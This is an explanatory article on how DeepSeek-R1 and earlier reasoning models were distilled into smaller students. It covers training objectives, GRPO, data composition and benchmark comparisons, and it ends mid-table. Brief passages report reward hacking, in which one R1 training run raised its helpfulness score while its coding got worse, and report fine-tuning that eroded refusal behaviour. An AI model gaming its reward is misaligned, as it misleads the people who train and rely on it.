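# Reasoning distillation from DeepSeek-R1 and the safety of the small models it produced

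## What is reasoning distillation, and who could do it before January 2025?

Reasoning distillation is a method of training one language model on the worked solutions of another. The stronger model, the teacher, writes out its reasoning and answers to a large set of problems, and the developer trains a usually smaller model, the student, to reproduce that text. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used its large reasoning model R1 as the teacher for six students. They had between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and DeepSeek put them all online for anyone to download. These R1-Distill models were very good at mathematics and code for their size. Because the models were public, outside researchers could also test what else the training had changed, particularly whether the students still refused harmful requests.

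### Where a model's behaviour comes from

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the tokens before it. It learns to do this in pretraining, when the developer runs trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code through the model and adjusts its parameters to raise the probability of the token that really came next. DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens to pretrain V3, its general-purpose model, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on its reasoning models. The result of pretraining is a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may write an answer, but it may also write four more questions, because exam papers often list questions one after another.

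To make the model more useful, developers usually continue with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which applies the same next-token training to requests paired with good responses. Reinforcement learning (RL) often follows. In RL, the model samples several answers to a prompt instead of copying a given response. A scoring rule grades the answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics, the rule can be a mechanical check of the final answer. For vaguer qualities such as helpfulness, developers tend to train a second model to do the grading. The result of this training is an instruction-tuned model, which follows requests.

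Models also learn to refuse at this stage. Developers include examples of refusals in the SFT data and give unsafe responses lower rewards during RL. DeepSeek, for example, trained a safety grader for R1 on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. The tendency to refuse is therefore stored in the same parameters as the model's algebra and French, and later training on another subject can disrupt it. DeepSeek's paper acknowledges that further fine-tuning could compromise the protections of public models.

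A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer. Ordinary models write short traces when asked, while reasoning models write long ones without being asked and include checks, corrections and fresh starts. On a set of 2024 competition problems, R1 averaged 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem, while OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-4o averaged 711 tokens for its whole response. R1 puts its trace between a pair of markers so that software can separate it from the answer.

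### Copying text and copying probabilities

Suppose the problem is *x*, and the teacher's response, trace and answer together, is the token sequence *t*₁ to *t*<sub>J</sub>. Reasoning distillation is SFT on that response, and it minimises

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{j=1}^{J} \log p_\theta(t_j \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{j-1})$$

This is the sum of the negative log-probabilities that the student, with parameters θ, assigns to the teacher's tokens. A token to which the student gives probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, while one at 0.01 adds 4.6. So training corrects the student most where the teacher wrote something the student would almost never have written, such as breaking off a calculation to recheck an earlier line.

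The word "distillation" originally meant training a small network to match the full set of probabilities that a large one assigned to every possible answer, including the wrong ones. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) described this method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, using the example of a photograph of a BMW. A good classifier gives very little probability to "garbage truck", but far more than it gives to "carrot", and that ratio carries information about how the classifier generalises. Because such probabilities are tiny, Hinton and colleagues first flattened the distribution by dividing the network's raw scores by a number they called the temperature.

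Distillation worked well on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained normally made 146. The same small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's flattened probabilities. The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected a single bias term, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, because the teacher's probabilities for other digits contained enough information about what a 3 looks like. A student can evidently learn things from a teacher that its training examples never show directly.

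For a language model, the same idea means matching the teacher's distribution *q* over the whole vocabulary *V* at each position:

$$L_{\text{KD}}(\theta) = -\sum_{j=1}^{J} \sum_{k \in V} q(k \mid x, t_{<j}) \, \log p_\theta(k \mid x, t_{<j})$$

If *q* puts all its weight on the one token the teacher actually wrote, the inner sum collapses to a single term and the SFT objective is what remains. The link between the two is closer than that makes it sound. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, working on machine translation, asked what it would take to match the teacher's distribution over entire sentences. The exact sum runs over an exponential number of possible sentences, so nobody can compute it. But it equals the average SFT loss over sentences drawn from the teacher, which means that training on sampled teacher text approximates it. (Kim and Rush themselves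 used the teacher's single most probable translation, as found by a search, and reported that this worked well even though that one sentence held only about 1.3% of the probability in German to English.)

Developers often discard the teacher's wrong answers before training. The student is then trained to match the teacher's distribution given that the answer is correct, which is a better distribution than the teacher's own.

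Training a student on a teacher's text requires only the text, whereas matching the teacher's full probabilities requires access to its internals, or at least to its scores for every token. So in principle, anyone who could read a strong model's reasoning could train a student on it. (Later work in on-policy distillation uses the teacher's token probabilities again, to correct what the student writes.)

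It was less clear whether the student would gain the teacher's ability or only its style. *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022) introduced *Fine-tune-CoT*, a method that used models of more than 100 billion parameters to teach step-by-step reasoning to students as small as 0.3 billion, with significant gains. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that open models trained to imitate proprietary ones such as ChatGPT picked up their style and persona but fell short on factuality, coding and problem solving. The two results are compatible if the outcome depends on what the copied text contains, because a long reasoning trace shows the student the steps to an answer, while a fluent answer shows little of how to reach it.

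### What outsiders could see in late 2024

OpenAI announced o1, the first widely known reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. The announcement post, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reported that o1 scored 74% on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. OpenAI attributed o1's performance to large-scale RL on the model's chain of thought and gave few other details.

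OpenAI also withheld the traces and showed users a model-written summary instead. Its main argument was about monitoring. It hoped one day to inspect the raw reasoning for signs of, say, manipulation, so it could not train the reasoning to look good, and without that training the reasoning was unfit to show to users. The post also listed "competitive advantage" as a factor. Whatever the motive, would-be distillers could not get the hidden text, which was the *t* in the SFT objective. Developers who used o1 through OpenAI's programming interface still paid for the hidden reasoning tokens, which the software developer Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, found frustrating.

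There was a legal barrier too. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2024) barred customers from using output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI", and its *Business terms* had a similar clause for companies. It was unclear how well such clauses could keep output from competitors. DeepSeek says in its R1 paper that the web pages it collected for pretraining V3 contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI models, so some of OpenAI's output reached a competitor without anyone deliberately asking for it.

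Alternatives began to appear in November. DeepSeek (2024) put R1-Lite-Preview on its chat site on the 20th, with the reasoning visible in real time, but had not yet released a model to download. The Qwen team at Alibaba released *QwQ-32B-Preview*, a model with 32.5 billion parameters and long, visible reasoning traces, whose weights could be downloaded under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Qwen called it experimental and warned that it could switch languages midway or reason in circles without reaching an answer, and that it needed "enhanced safety measures". In late 2024, then, the choice was more or less between a strong teacher with hidden traces and a somewhat weaker one with readable traces and these flaws.

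### Two attempts

A group led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University took the first route, distilling from o1 through its API in the second part of *O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024). The API hid o1's reasoning. According to *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a survey of attempts to reproduce o1, the group prompted o1-mini, a smaller model, to expand its summary into a long solution. The training text was therefore a reconstruction, and nobody outside OpenAI could tell how closely it resembled the original reasoning.

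The student was Qwen2.5-Math-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model that was already strong at mathematics. Huang and colleagues gathered olympiad-level problems with numerical answers and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the existing solutions at greater length. They fine-tuned the student first on these rewritten solutions, to adapt it to long answers, and then on tens of thousands of samples distilled from o1. The student solved 13 of the 30 AIME problems from 2024, while o1-preview, which OpenAI had released in September, solved 12.

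A difference of one problem out of thirty could easily be luck, and o1-mini, the actual teacher, solved 21. Huang and colleagues also give no score for the student before training, so their figures do not show how much the o1 text added. They do show that an outside group could train a model to match o1-preview on this test using plain SFT, without RL or search.

The paper spends much of its length warning readers against its own method. Huang and colleagues suspected that other groups were distilling from o1 without saying so and presenting the scores as technical progress. They argued that a student model can never truly surpass its teacher, so a field that relies on distillation would always trail whoever trained the teachers. They also worried that young researchers would learn to collect outputs without ever building a search algorithm or an RL system, but they still called distillation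 a valuable tool. Huang and colleagues did not disclose all of their own distillation work, and a footnote cites OpenAI's terms as the reason.

NovaSky, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, took the other route in January 2025, shortly before R1 came out. According to its *Sky-T1* post, the team trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model without long reasoning, on about 17,000 examples from QwQ-32B-Preview. Roughly 10,000 were mathematics and 5,000 were code. The team checked each answer against the known solution, or ran the code against tests, and discarded the failures. GPT-4o-mini then rewrote the remaining traces in a tidier format. Training took 19 hours on eight H100 graphics processors, at a cost of about $450 at commercial rental prices. That sum covers only this last step, not what Alibaba spent on the teacher and the starting model.

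| Test | Student | Teacher | Starting model | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues: AIME 2024 | 43.3% | 70.0% | not given | 40.0% |
| Huang and colleagues: MATH-500 (competition problems) | 87.2% | 90.0% | not given | 85.5% |
| NovaSky: AIME 2024 | 43.3% | 50.0% | 16.7% | 40.0% |
| NovaSky: MATH-500 | 82.4% | 85.4% | 76.2% | 81.4% |
| NovaSky: GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 56.8% | 52.5% | 45.5% | 75.2% |

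Unlike the Shanghai paper, this one gives the starting model's scores, and the increase on AIME from 16.7% to 43.3% is hard to attribute to chance. The press somewhat overstated the result. Campus Technology's *UC Berkeley Announces Sky-T1-32B Open Source AI Model* (2025) described the model as outshining "competitors like OpenAI's o1". NovaSky had compared it with o1-preview, and the full o1 scored far higher on AIME.

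Sky-T1 beat its teacher, QwQ, by four points on the science test, which is some evidence against the claim that a student can never pass its teacher. The margin is small and comes from one test, and Sky-T1 lost to QwQ on both mathematics tests. Still, filtering gives a reason why a student could pass its teacher, because NovaSky trained Sky-T1 only on QwQ's correct solutions.

Model size looked like a more serious limit. NovaSky tried students of 7 and 14 billion parameters and got only modest gains. A 14-billion-parameter coding model improved from 42.6% to 46.3% on a programming benchmark, and the smaller models often fell into repeating themselves. The mix of training data also mattered. Three to four thousand mathematics problems were enough to reach 43.3% on AIME, but adding code lowered the score to 36.7%, and the team had to add harder problems of both kinds to recover the loss.

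Neither project set out to study safety, but Huang and colleagues did test for it. They fine-tuned a general instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, on 10,750 question-and-answer pairs from the mathematical data, half of them translated into Chinese, and asked it 600 safety questions before and after. The overall share of safe responses fell from 94.3% to 93.0%, a difference of eight answers. On one of the three question sets, WildSafety, it fell from 92% to 86.5%, while on another it rose slightly. Nothing in the training data was harmful. OpenAI had taught o1 its safety rules and how to reason about them, and o1-preview gave safe responses to 93.4% of OpenAI's harder test prompts, compared with 71.4% for GPT-4o. Mathematics traces would pass on little of that safety training.

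R1 gave outsiders a strong teacher whose reasoning traces they could read. Its release also raised two questions that earlier attempts had barely addressed. The first was whether a small model should learn reasoning from a teacher's text or through its own trial and error in RL. DeepSeek tried both on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and reported that the distilled version performed much better. The second was whether the student picks up the teacher's conduct along with its skill. The student might adopt the teacher's way of handling harmful requests, keep the refusals of its starting model, or lose some of both, and mathematics scores don't show which has happened.

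## What did DeepSeek report about distillation and reinforcement learning?

DeepSeek (2025) released R1 and its six distilled students on 20 January 2025 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, modify and sell the models. The company wrote "Distill & commercialize freely!" in its release note and allowed customers to train their own models on R1's output, whereas OpenAI's terms prohibited using its output to train competing models. DeepSeek published the technical details in a preprint, *DeepSeek-R1*, and then in a longer, peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, which appeared in Nature in September 2025. Most of the data counts, training settings and costs are in the supplement to the Nature version.

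The students learned from text that DeepSeek collected partway through R1's own training, so the steps of that training matter for what follows.

### Trial and error: R1-Zero

DeepSeek first built an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying RL directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, with no SFT beforehand. (V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only part of the network, so only about 37 billion parameters are active at a time.)

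A program graded the answers. In mathematics, it compared the final answer with a reference and gave a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, it ran the solution against test cases. The model also received a reward for putting its reasoning between the required markers. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. It also avoided using a trained model as the grader because, under heavy reinforcement learning, a model can learn to write answers that such a grader scores highly but that are not good, which researchers call reward hacking.

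DeepSeek's RL algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question *q*, the model writes a group of *G* answers, and each answer *o*<sub>i</sub> gets a reward *r*<sub>i</sub>. The trainer then computes each answer's advantage, which is how much better or worse it did than the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

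Suppose the model writes 16 answers and 4 are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. Training makes the four correct answers more likely and the twelve wrong ones less likely. If only 1 of the 16 is correct, it gets +3.87 and the rest get −0.26, so a rare success has a large effect on the model. If all 16 are wrong or all 16 are right, every reward equals the mean, and the accuracy reward gives the model no direction. So a model trained this way mostly learns from questions it can already answer some of the time, which is a problem for a weak model facing hard questions.

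The advantages go into an objective that the trainer maximises:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)\right], \quad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(o_i \mid q)}$$

Here ρ<sub>i</sub> is the probability of the answer under the model being trained, divided by its probability under the version that generated it. The clip removes any further gain once ρ<sub>i</sub> passes 1 + ε, so training can't keep raising the objective by making an answer that happened to score well ever more likely. The last term, with weight β, penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy. Thousands of training steps move the model a long way, so DeepSeek periodically replaced the reference copy with the latest model.

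The more common algorithm, PPO, judges each answer using a second network, about as large as the model itself, that predicts the eventual reward from a partial response. DeepSeek says this prediction is very hard for long reasoning traces, since the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote early on. In a test on a 16-billion-parameter coding model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when PPO used a common default setting, and nearly matched it after careful tuning. So GRPO's main advantage was that it needed less memory and tuning.

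In the preprint, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. The Nature version gives a final score of 77.9%. On the hardest of the MATH benchmark's five difficulty levels, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. DeepSeek also counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" in the model's output and found five to seven times as many at the end of training as at the start. But R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and often mixed languages.

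### The four stages of R1

R1 was meant to keep R1-Zero's ability and be pleasant to use. DeepSeek trained it in four stages, starting again from V3-Base.

The first stage, the "cold start", was a small round of SFT. DeepSeek had R1-Zero answer thousands of reasoning questions several times each and kept the answers that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some traces in a more conversational style, a language model rewrote others to match, and people checked the results. DeepSeek chose this style largely for commercial reasons, because users preferred reasoning in the first person. It concedes that the style can also lead users to trust the model more than they should.

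DeepSeek then trained the model with RL on problems with checkable answers, much as it had for R1-Zero. It added a reward for language consistency, equal to the proportion of words in the trace that were in the intended language. This reward slightly reduced performance but made the traces readable.

When that RL stopped producing gains, DeepSeek used the resulting model to write hundreds of thousands of solutions, added general-purpose examples, and used the whole set for a large round of SFT. This round started again from V3-Base, so gains from the earlier stages carried over only through the training text.

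Finally, DeepSeek ran RL on a wider range of prompts, adding trained graders for helpfulness and harmlessness to the mechanical checks. At this stage it did run into reward hacking. In one run, the helpfulness score kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming.

DeepSeek saved the model after each stage and tested these checkpoints on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems:

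| Model | Training | Medium problems solved | Hard problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RL only | 58.8% | 17.1% |
| Dev1 | Cold-start SFT | 73.3% | 23.2% |
| Dev2 | Dev1 plus reasoning RL | 81.8% | 30.4% |
| Dev3 | V3-Base plus the large SFT round | 81.4% | 33.2% |
| R1 | Dev3 plus the final RL | 83.5% | 34.4% |

Dev1 was trained on only a few thousand examples but solved more of these problems than R1-Zero, which had a long RL run. Pure RL was evidently a poor way to learn programming, even with 671 billion parameters. Dev3 was also distilled, since it learned from text that Dev2 generated. It matched Dev2 on medium problems and did slightly better on hard ones, perhaps because DeepSeek had discarded Dev2's wrong answers.

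### The 804,745 samples

DeepSeek trained the six students on the same text it used for the large SFT round. The company describes this text as generated with R1, which is slightly inaccurate. The reasoning traces came from Dev2, before the final training stage and its harmlessness reward, and much of the rest came from the data DeepSeek had used to fine-tune V3.

| Domain | Samples | Average tokens | Share of all tokens |
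|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 | 56% |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 | 36% |
| STEM (science questions) | 10,124 | 4,929 | 1% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 | 1% |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 | 6% |
| Total | 804,745 | 5,355 | 100% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. The share of tokens matters because SFT sums the loss over tokens, so a long sample counts for more than a short one. General examples make up 22% of the samples but 6% of the tokens, while mathematics and code together make up 92% of the tokens.

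For the reasoning samples, DeepSeek had the model answer each prompt several times and kept only the correct ones. V3 compared an answer with the known solution when a fixed rule could not check it. DeepSeek also dropped traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code.

One published sample shows the kind of trace the student models were trained on. The problem is to find the one positive integer *n* that makes a certain minimum sum an integer. The model tries a geometric picture, switches to calculus and reduces the problem to finding *n* for which *n*⁴ + 289 is a perfect square. Partway through, it writes "Wait, that seems too simplified. Let me check my steps" and goes back over its derivation line by line. It finds *n* = 12, substitutes it into the formula, gets 145 and only then gives its answer. DeepSeek argues that ordinary SFT can hold reasoning back because solutions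 written by people often omit this checking and rethinking.

The general samples cover writing, factual questions, translation, questions about the model itself and some software engineering. Many also include a reasoning trace. For example, the model plans a rhyme scheme and a twist before writing a short poem that must end "was tentacles all along". Its reply to a simple greeting has no trace.

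### Six students

DeepSeek trained each student on this set for two to three epochs (passes through the data), using only SFT. Each batch held 64 samples of up to 32,768 tokens. The learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, fell gradually to a tenth of its starting value.

| Student | Starting model | Initial learning rate | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
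| Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 7 × 10⁻⁵ | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |

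All scores are percentages, averaged over several attempts at each problem. Five of the six starting models were base models, which had no refusal training that the new data could weaken. The 70-billion-parameter student started from an instruction-tuned model, Llama 3.3, which DeepSeek chose because it reasoned slightly better than Llama 3.1.

Even the smallest student beat two leading general-purpose models at mathematics, scoring 28.9% on AIME against 16.0% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 9.3% for GPT-4o. Its advantage did not carry over to other subjects, and it solved about half as many LiveCodeBench problems as GPT-4o. DeepSeek wrote in the preprint that the 7-billion-parameter student beat models like GPT-4o "across the board", but its own table shows GPT-4o slightly ahead on the GPQA science questions, with 49.9% against the student's 49.1%.

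Bigger students generally did better, but not by much past 14 billion parameters. On AIME, the 70-billion-parameter student did worse than the 32-billion-parameter one, though the two also started from different model families.

NovaSky had seen only modest gains when it trained students of 7 and 14 billion parameters. DeepSeek used a stronger teacher and about 47 times as many examples, and its 14-billion-parameter student outscored NovaSky's teacher, QwQ-32B-Preview, on every test DeepSeek reported.

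Outside testing provides some confirmation that the students were good. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests, reports on its results page *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B* that this student scored 87% on the hardest level of MATH and 51% on a set of mock AIME problems. DeepSeek's much larger V3 model from the month before scored 65% and 16%. OpenAI's o1 was still well ahead, at 95% and 73%.

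### The comparison at 32 billion parameters

These results do not show that distillation was the best way to train a small model. DeepSeek also tried training Qwen2.5-32B, the base model for its 32-billion-parameter student, with the reinforcement learning method that had worked for R1-Zero.

The RL run lasted more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, code and science problems. At each step the model wrote 16 answers of up to 32,768 tokens to each of 32 questions, or 512 answers in all. The weight β on the drift penalty was 0.001, and DeepSeek updated the reference copy every 400 steps. DeepSeek called the resulting model DeepSeek-R1-Zero-Qwen-32B in the preprint and Qwen2.5-32B-Zero in the Nature version.

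| Test | Qwen2.5-32B-Zero (RL only) | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (distilled) | Difference | QwQ-32B-Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 | +25.6 | 50.0 |
| AIME 2024, majority vote of 64 answers | 60.0 | 83.3 | +23.3 | 60.0 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 | +2.7 | 90.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 | +7.1 | 54.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2 | 57.2 | +17.0 | 41.9 |

The distilled model scored higher than the RL-only model on every test. AIME has only 30 problems, but with majority voting the distilled model solved 25 of them and the RL-only model solved 18. The small gap on MATH-500 is less informative because both models solved more than 90% of the problems.

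The RL run matched QwQ-32B-Preview. DeepSeek gives no score for Qwen2.5-32B before RL, but the instruction-tuned version scored 16.7% on the same AIME in NovaSky's tests, so RL probably improved the model a lot.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that the distilled 32-billion-parameter student scored nearly as well on AIME 2024 as Dev2, the model that wrote the traces. Dev2 scored 74.0%, 1.4 points more than the student.

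DeepSeek concluded that distilling a stronger model into a smaller one "yields excellent results", while a small model trained with the large-scale RL described in the paper needs enormous computing power and "may not even achieve the performance of distillation". It also concluded that distillation is "both economical and effective", but that going beyond what existing models can do may still take stronger base models and more RL.

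These statements are fairly careful. DeepSeek went further in the preprint's introduction, writing that the comparison shows reasoning patterns discovered by larger base models are "crucial" for improving reasoning. A comparison of two models can't easily support that claim about why the distilled model did better.

### Smaller models and the Nature version

In the Nature version, DeepSeek reported failures that it had left out of the preprint. Early in the project, it tried RL on a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME. As their answers grew longer, the models repeated themselves and made no use of the extra length. RL began to work only with models of 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters, and DeepSeek advised other researchers to use sufficiently large models.

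However, the same supplement contains evidence that RL can work on a 7-billion-parameter model. After DeepSeek ran about 10,000 steps of RL on Qwen2-Math-7B, the model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME and 18.1% on the 2025 AIME. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2-Math-7B scored 7.9% and 4.6%.

DeepSeek does not explain why one small model failed and another succeeded. A plausible reason is that Qwen2-Math-7B specialized in mathematics, so it would more often have had a correct answer among its 16 attempts, and GRPO needs at least one to learn from. If so, whether reinforcement learning works depends less on a model's size than on how much it can already do. The gains from reinforcement learning were still modest next to those from distillation. The distilled 7-billion-parameter student scored 55.5% on the 2024 test, but it came from a newer Qwen model, so the two scores are not a clean comparison.

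DeepSeek chose Qwen2-Math-7B to make sure the starting model had not seen any reasoning traces. Alibaba had released it in August 2024, before o1 came out, so it could not have picked up o1's reasoning from the web. RL still improved it, which is evidence that the method does not depend on copied traces. This result is relevant to press reports in January 2025 that people at OpenAI thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on the output of OpenAI's models, which would mean that R1 was itself distilled.

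*Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a Nature news article reprinted in Scientific American, reports that DeepSeek told the paper's referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI models. Lewis Tunstall, a referee from the AI company Hugging Face, said he couldn't be completely sure, but that other labs' replications suggested the recipe was good enough without OpenAI's examples. DeepSeek has not published its training data, so outsiders cannot inspect it to verify the company's claim or to check whether any of the 395,285 mathematics samples resemble the test problems.

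### What the comparison leaves open

DeepSeek trained the RL-only model with the weaker R1-Zero recipe, which lacked R1's cold start, language reward and later round of SFT. Even at full size, this recipe produced a weaker programmer. R1-Zero scored 50.0% on LiveCodeBench, below both R1 (65.9%) and the distilled 32-billion-parameter student. Some of the 17-point gap between the distilled and RL-only 32-billion-parameter models may therefore come from the missing stages rather than from the lack of a large teacher. A fairer comparison would have put the RL-only model through all four stages of R1's training, using traces it had written itself.

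The two models also learned from different questions. R1's RL used about 65,000 prompts in mathematics, code and science. DeepSeek doesn't say whether the 32-billion-parameter run used the same prompts, but if it did, each came up about five times. The distilled model was trained on more than 600,000 reasoning samples, plus logic puzzles and general requests. Some of its mathematics and science questions had answers that no simple rule could check, so the first round of RL could not have used them. The broader set of problems might have helped the distilled model regardless of which model had solved them.

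DeepSeek ran a controlled comparison only at 32 billion parameters, with one RL run and one set of RL settings, and does not report repeating it. A different learning rate or a longer run might have narrowed the gap. Other groups later tested some of these choices.

DeepSeek also treated distillation and RL as alternatives, although R1's own training used both. It could have distilled the small model first and then applied RL. In the preprint, it wrote that RL on the distilled models "yields significant further gains", but it gave no figures and left the question to other researchers. It did run thousands of steps of RL on the distilled 7-billion-parameter student to study the language reward. A developer with access to R1's traces was probably choosing between distillation alone and distillation followed by RL, and DeepSeek published no comparison of those.

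Finally, DeepSeek did not give the two methods equal computing budgets. It published no cost for the 32-billion-parameter RL run or for training the students, so it gave no figures to support calling distillation "economical". A rough count of the computation on the small models alone does favour distillation. Over 10,000 steps, the RL model generated more than 5 million answers and then trained on them, while the student trained on 804,745 samples two or three times and generated none.

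But the student's lessons had to come from somewhere. DeepSeek put the cost of R1 at about 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour:

- 101,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero, which supplied the cold-start examples
- 5,000 for creating the SFT data
- 41,000 for training R1 itself

Some of the 41,000 GPU-hours went to the final RL stage, which was not needed to generate the students' training traces. But none of these figures include the cost of V3-Base, which Scientific American put at about $6 million.

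Whether to count those costs depends on who is training the model. DeepSeek had already paid for R1, and a university could download R1's weights for free, so for either of them the extra cost of a distilled student was small. A company trying to build the strongest model in the world would have no stronger model to distill from, and would have to pay for the trial and error itself.

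## Does distillation still win when others make the comparison?

DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model beat its RL-only counterpart by 25.6 points on the 2024 AIME, but the comparison used only one RL run with one recipe. Some gap is to be expected because a model learns almost nothing through GRPO from questions it almost never solves.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt and writes 16 answers. The chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%. The other 85% of the time, RL gets no signal from the problem. With distillation, the student sees a worked solution every time, as long as the teacher can solve the problem.

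The illustration understates RL's chances a little because it holds the success rate fixed. If training returns to the problem five times, the chance of at least one correct answer rises to 55%, and practice on easier problems may raise the model's success rate in the meantime. At a success rate of 10%, the chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts is 81%. So a teacher should help most when the questions are far beyond the student, and a developer who picks RL questions of the right difficulty should be able to close much of the gap.

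Other groups have since compared the two methods, and their results range from a clear win for distillation to a modest win for RL.

### Outside comparisons

Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, started from Qwen2.5-32B, the same base model that DeepSeek used. Zero-RL means RL applied directly to a base model, as in R1-Zero. They collected all 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, had R1 write one solution to each, and fine-tuned the base model on these solutions for five epochs. R1 solved 85.4% of the problems, and the group kept its wrong solutions in the training data.

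Hu and colleagues did not run RL themselves. They tested three RL models that other groups had already released, all built on Qwen2.5-32B:

| Test | Distilled on 920 traces | DAPO (RL, 17,000 questions) | ORZ (RL, 57,000) | SimpleRL (RL, 8,000) | Starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 61.2 | 50.6 | 41.9 | 27.3 | 16.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 50.0 | 32.9 | 33.3 | 10.2 | 8.3 |
| HMMT 2025 (a harder competition) | 34.6 | 13.8 | 20.9 | 5.4 | 1.9 |
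| GPQA Diamond | 60.0 | 48.7 | 57.7 | 48.4 | 34.9 |
| MATH-500 | 93.8 | 68.0 | 90.7 | 89.2 | 70.1 |

The distilled model came first on every test. It had an advantage on AIME because it was trained only on old AIME problems, though the training data for some of the RL models also included some of them. That advantage should matter less on HMMT, where the distilled model still came first. On the science questions, ORZ came within 2.3 points of it.

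These scores also suggest that a small number of traces can produce most of the gain from distillation. DeepSeek's student, trained on about 800,000 samples, scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, so training on 920 traces achieved roughly four-fifths of that student's improvement over the starting model. The best RL model, DAPO, scored only slightly higher than DeepSeek's RL run, which scored 47.0%.

Hu and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' wording. The distilled model often wrote words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively", as R1 does, while the base model and the RL models hardly ever did. When the researchers blocked the distilled model from producing these words, its AIME 2024 score fell from 61.2% to 50.3%, about level with DAPO. When it could not write "wait", the model sometimes switched to Chinese to express the same doubt. This fits the missing-signal argument.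 RL can make a habit more frequent if the model already shows it now and then, but there is little to reinforce if the habit is nearly absent, whereas a trace demonstrates it directly.

The French company Mistral reported a different result in *Magistral* (2025). It started with Mistral Small 3, an instruction-tuned model with 24 billion parameters. The teacher was Magistral Medium, a larger Mistral model trained to reason through RL alone. Mistral fine-tuned one copy of the small model on the teacher's traces for four epochs, trained a second copy with RL only, and used both methods on a third. Mistral does not say how many traces it used.

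To choose problems for RL, Mistral began with 699,000 mathematics problems and removed those whose answers a program couldn't check, which left 501,000. It then had a model attempt each problem 16 times and removed those the model never solved or solved too easily. Mistral trained a 24-billion-parameter model on the remaining problems and used this stronger model to filter the whole collection again, which left 38,000. It repeated the filtering because the weaker model had probably rejected many hard but solvable problems. This process directly addresses the missing signal by keeping problems that yield a mixture of right and wrong answers.

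Mistral also changed GRPO by removing the penalty for drifting from a reference copy, dropping every group of answers that were all right or all wrong, and raising the clipping limit so that rare tokens could gain probability faster.

| Test | Distilled | RL only | RL's lead over distillation | Distilled, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
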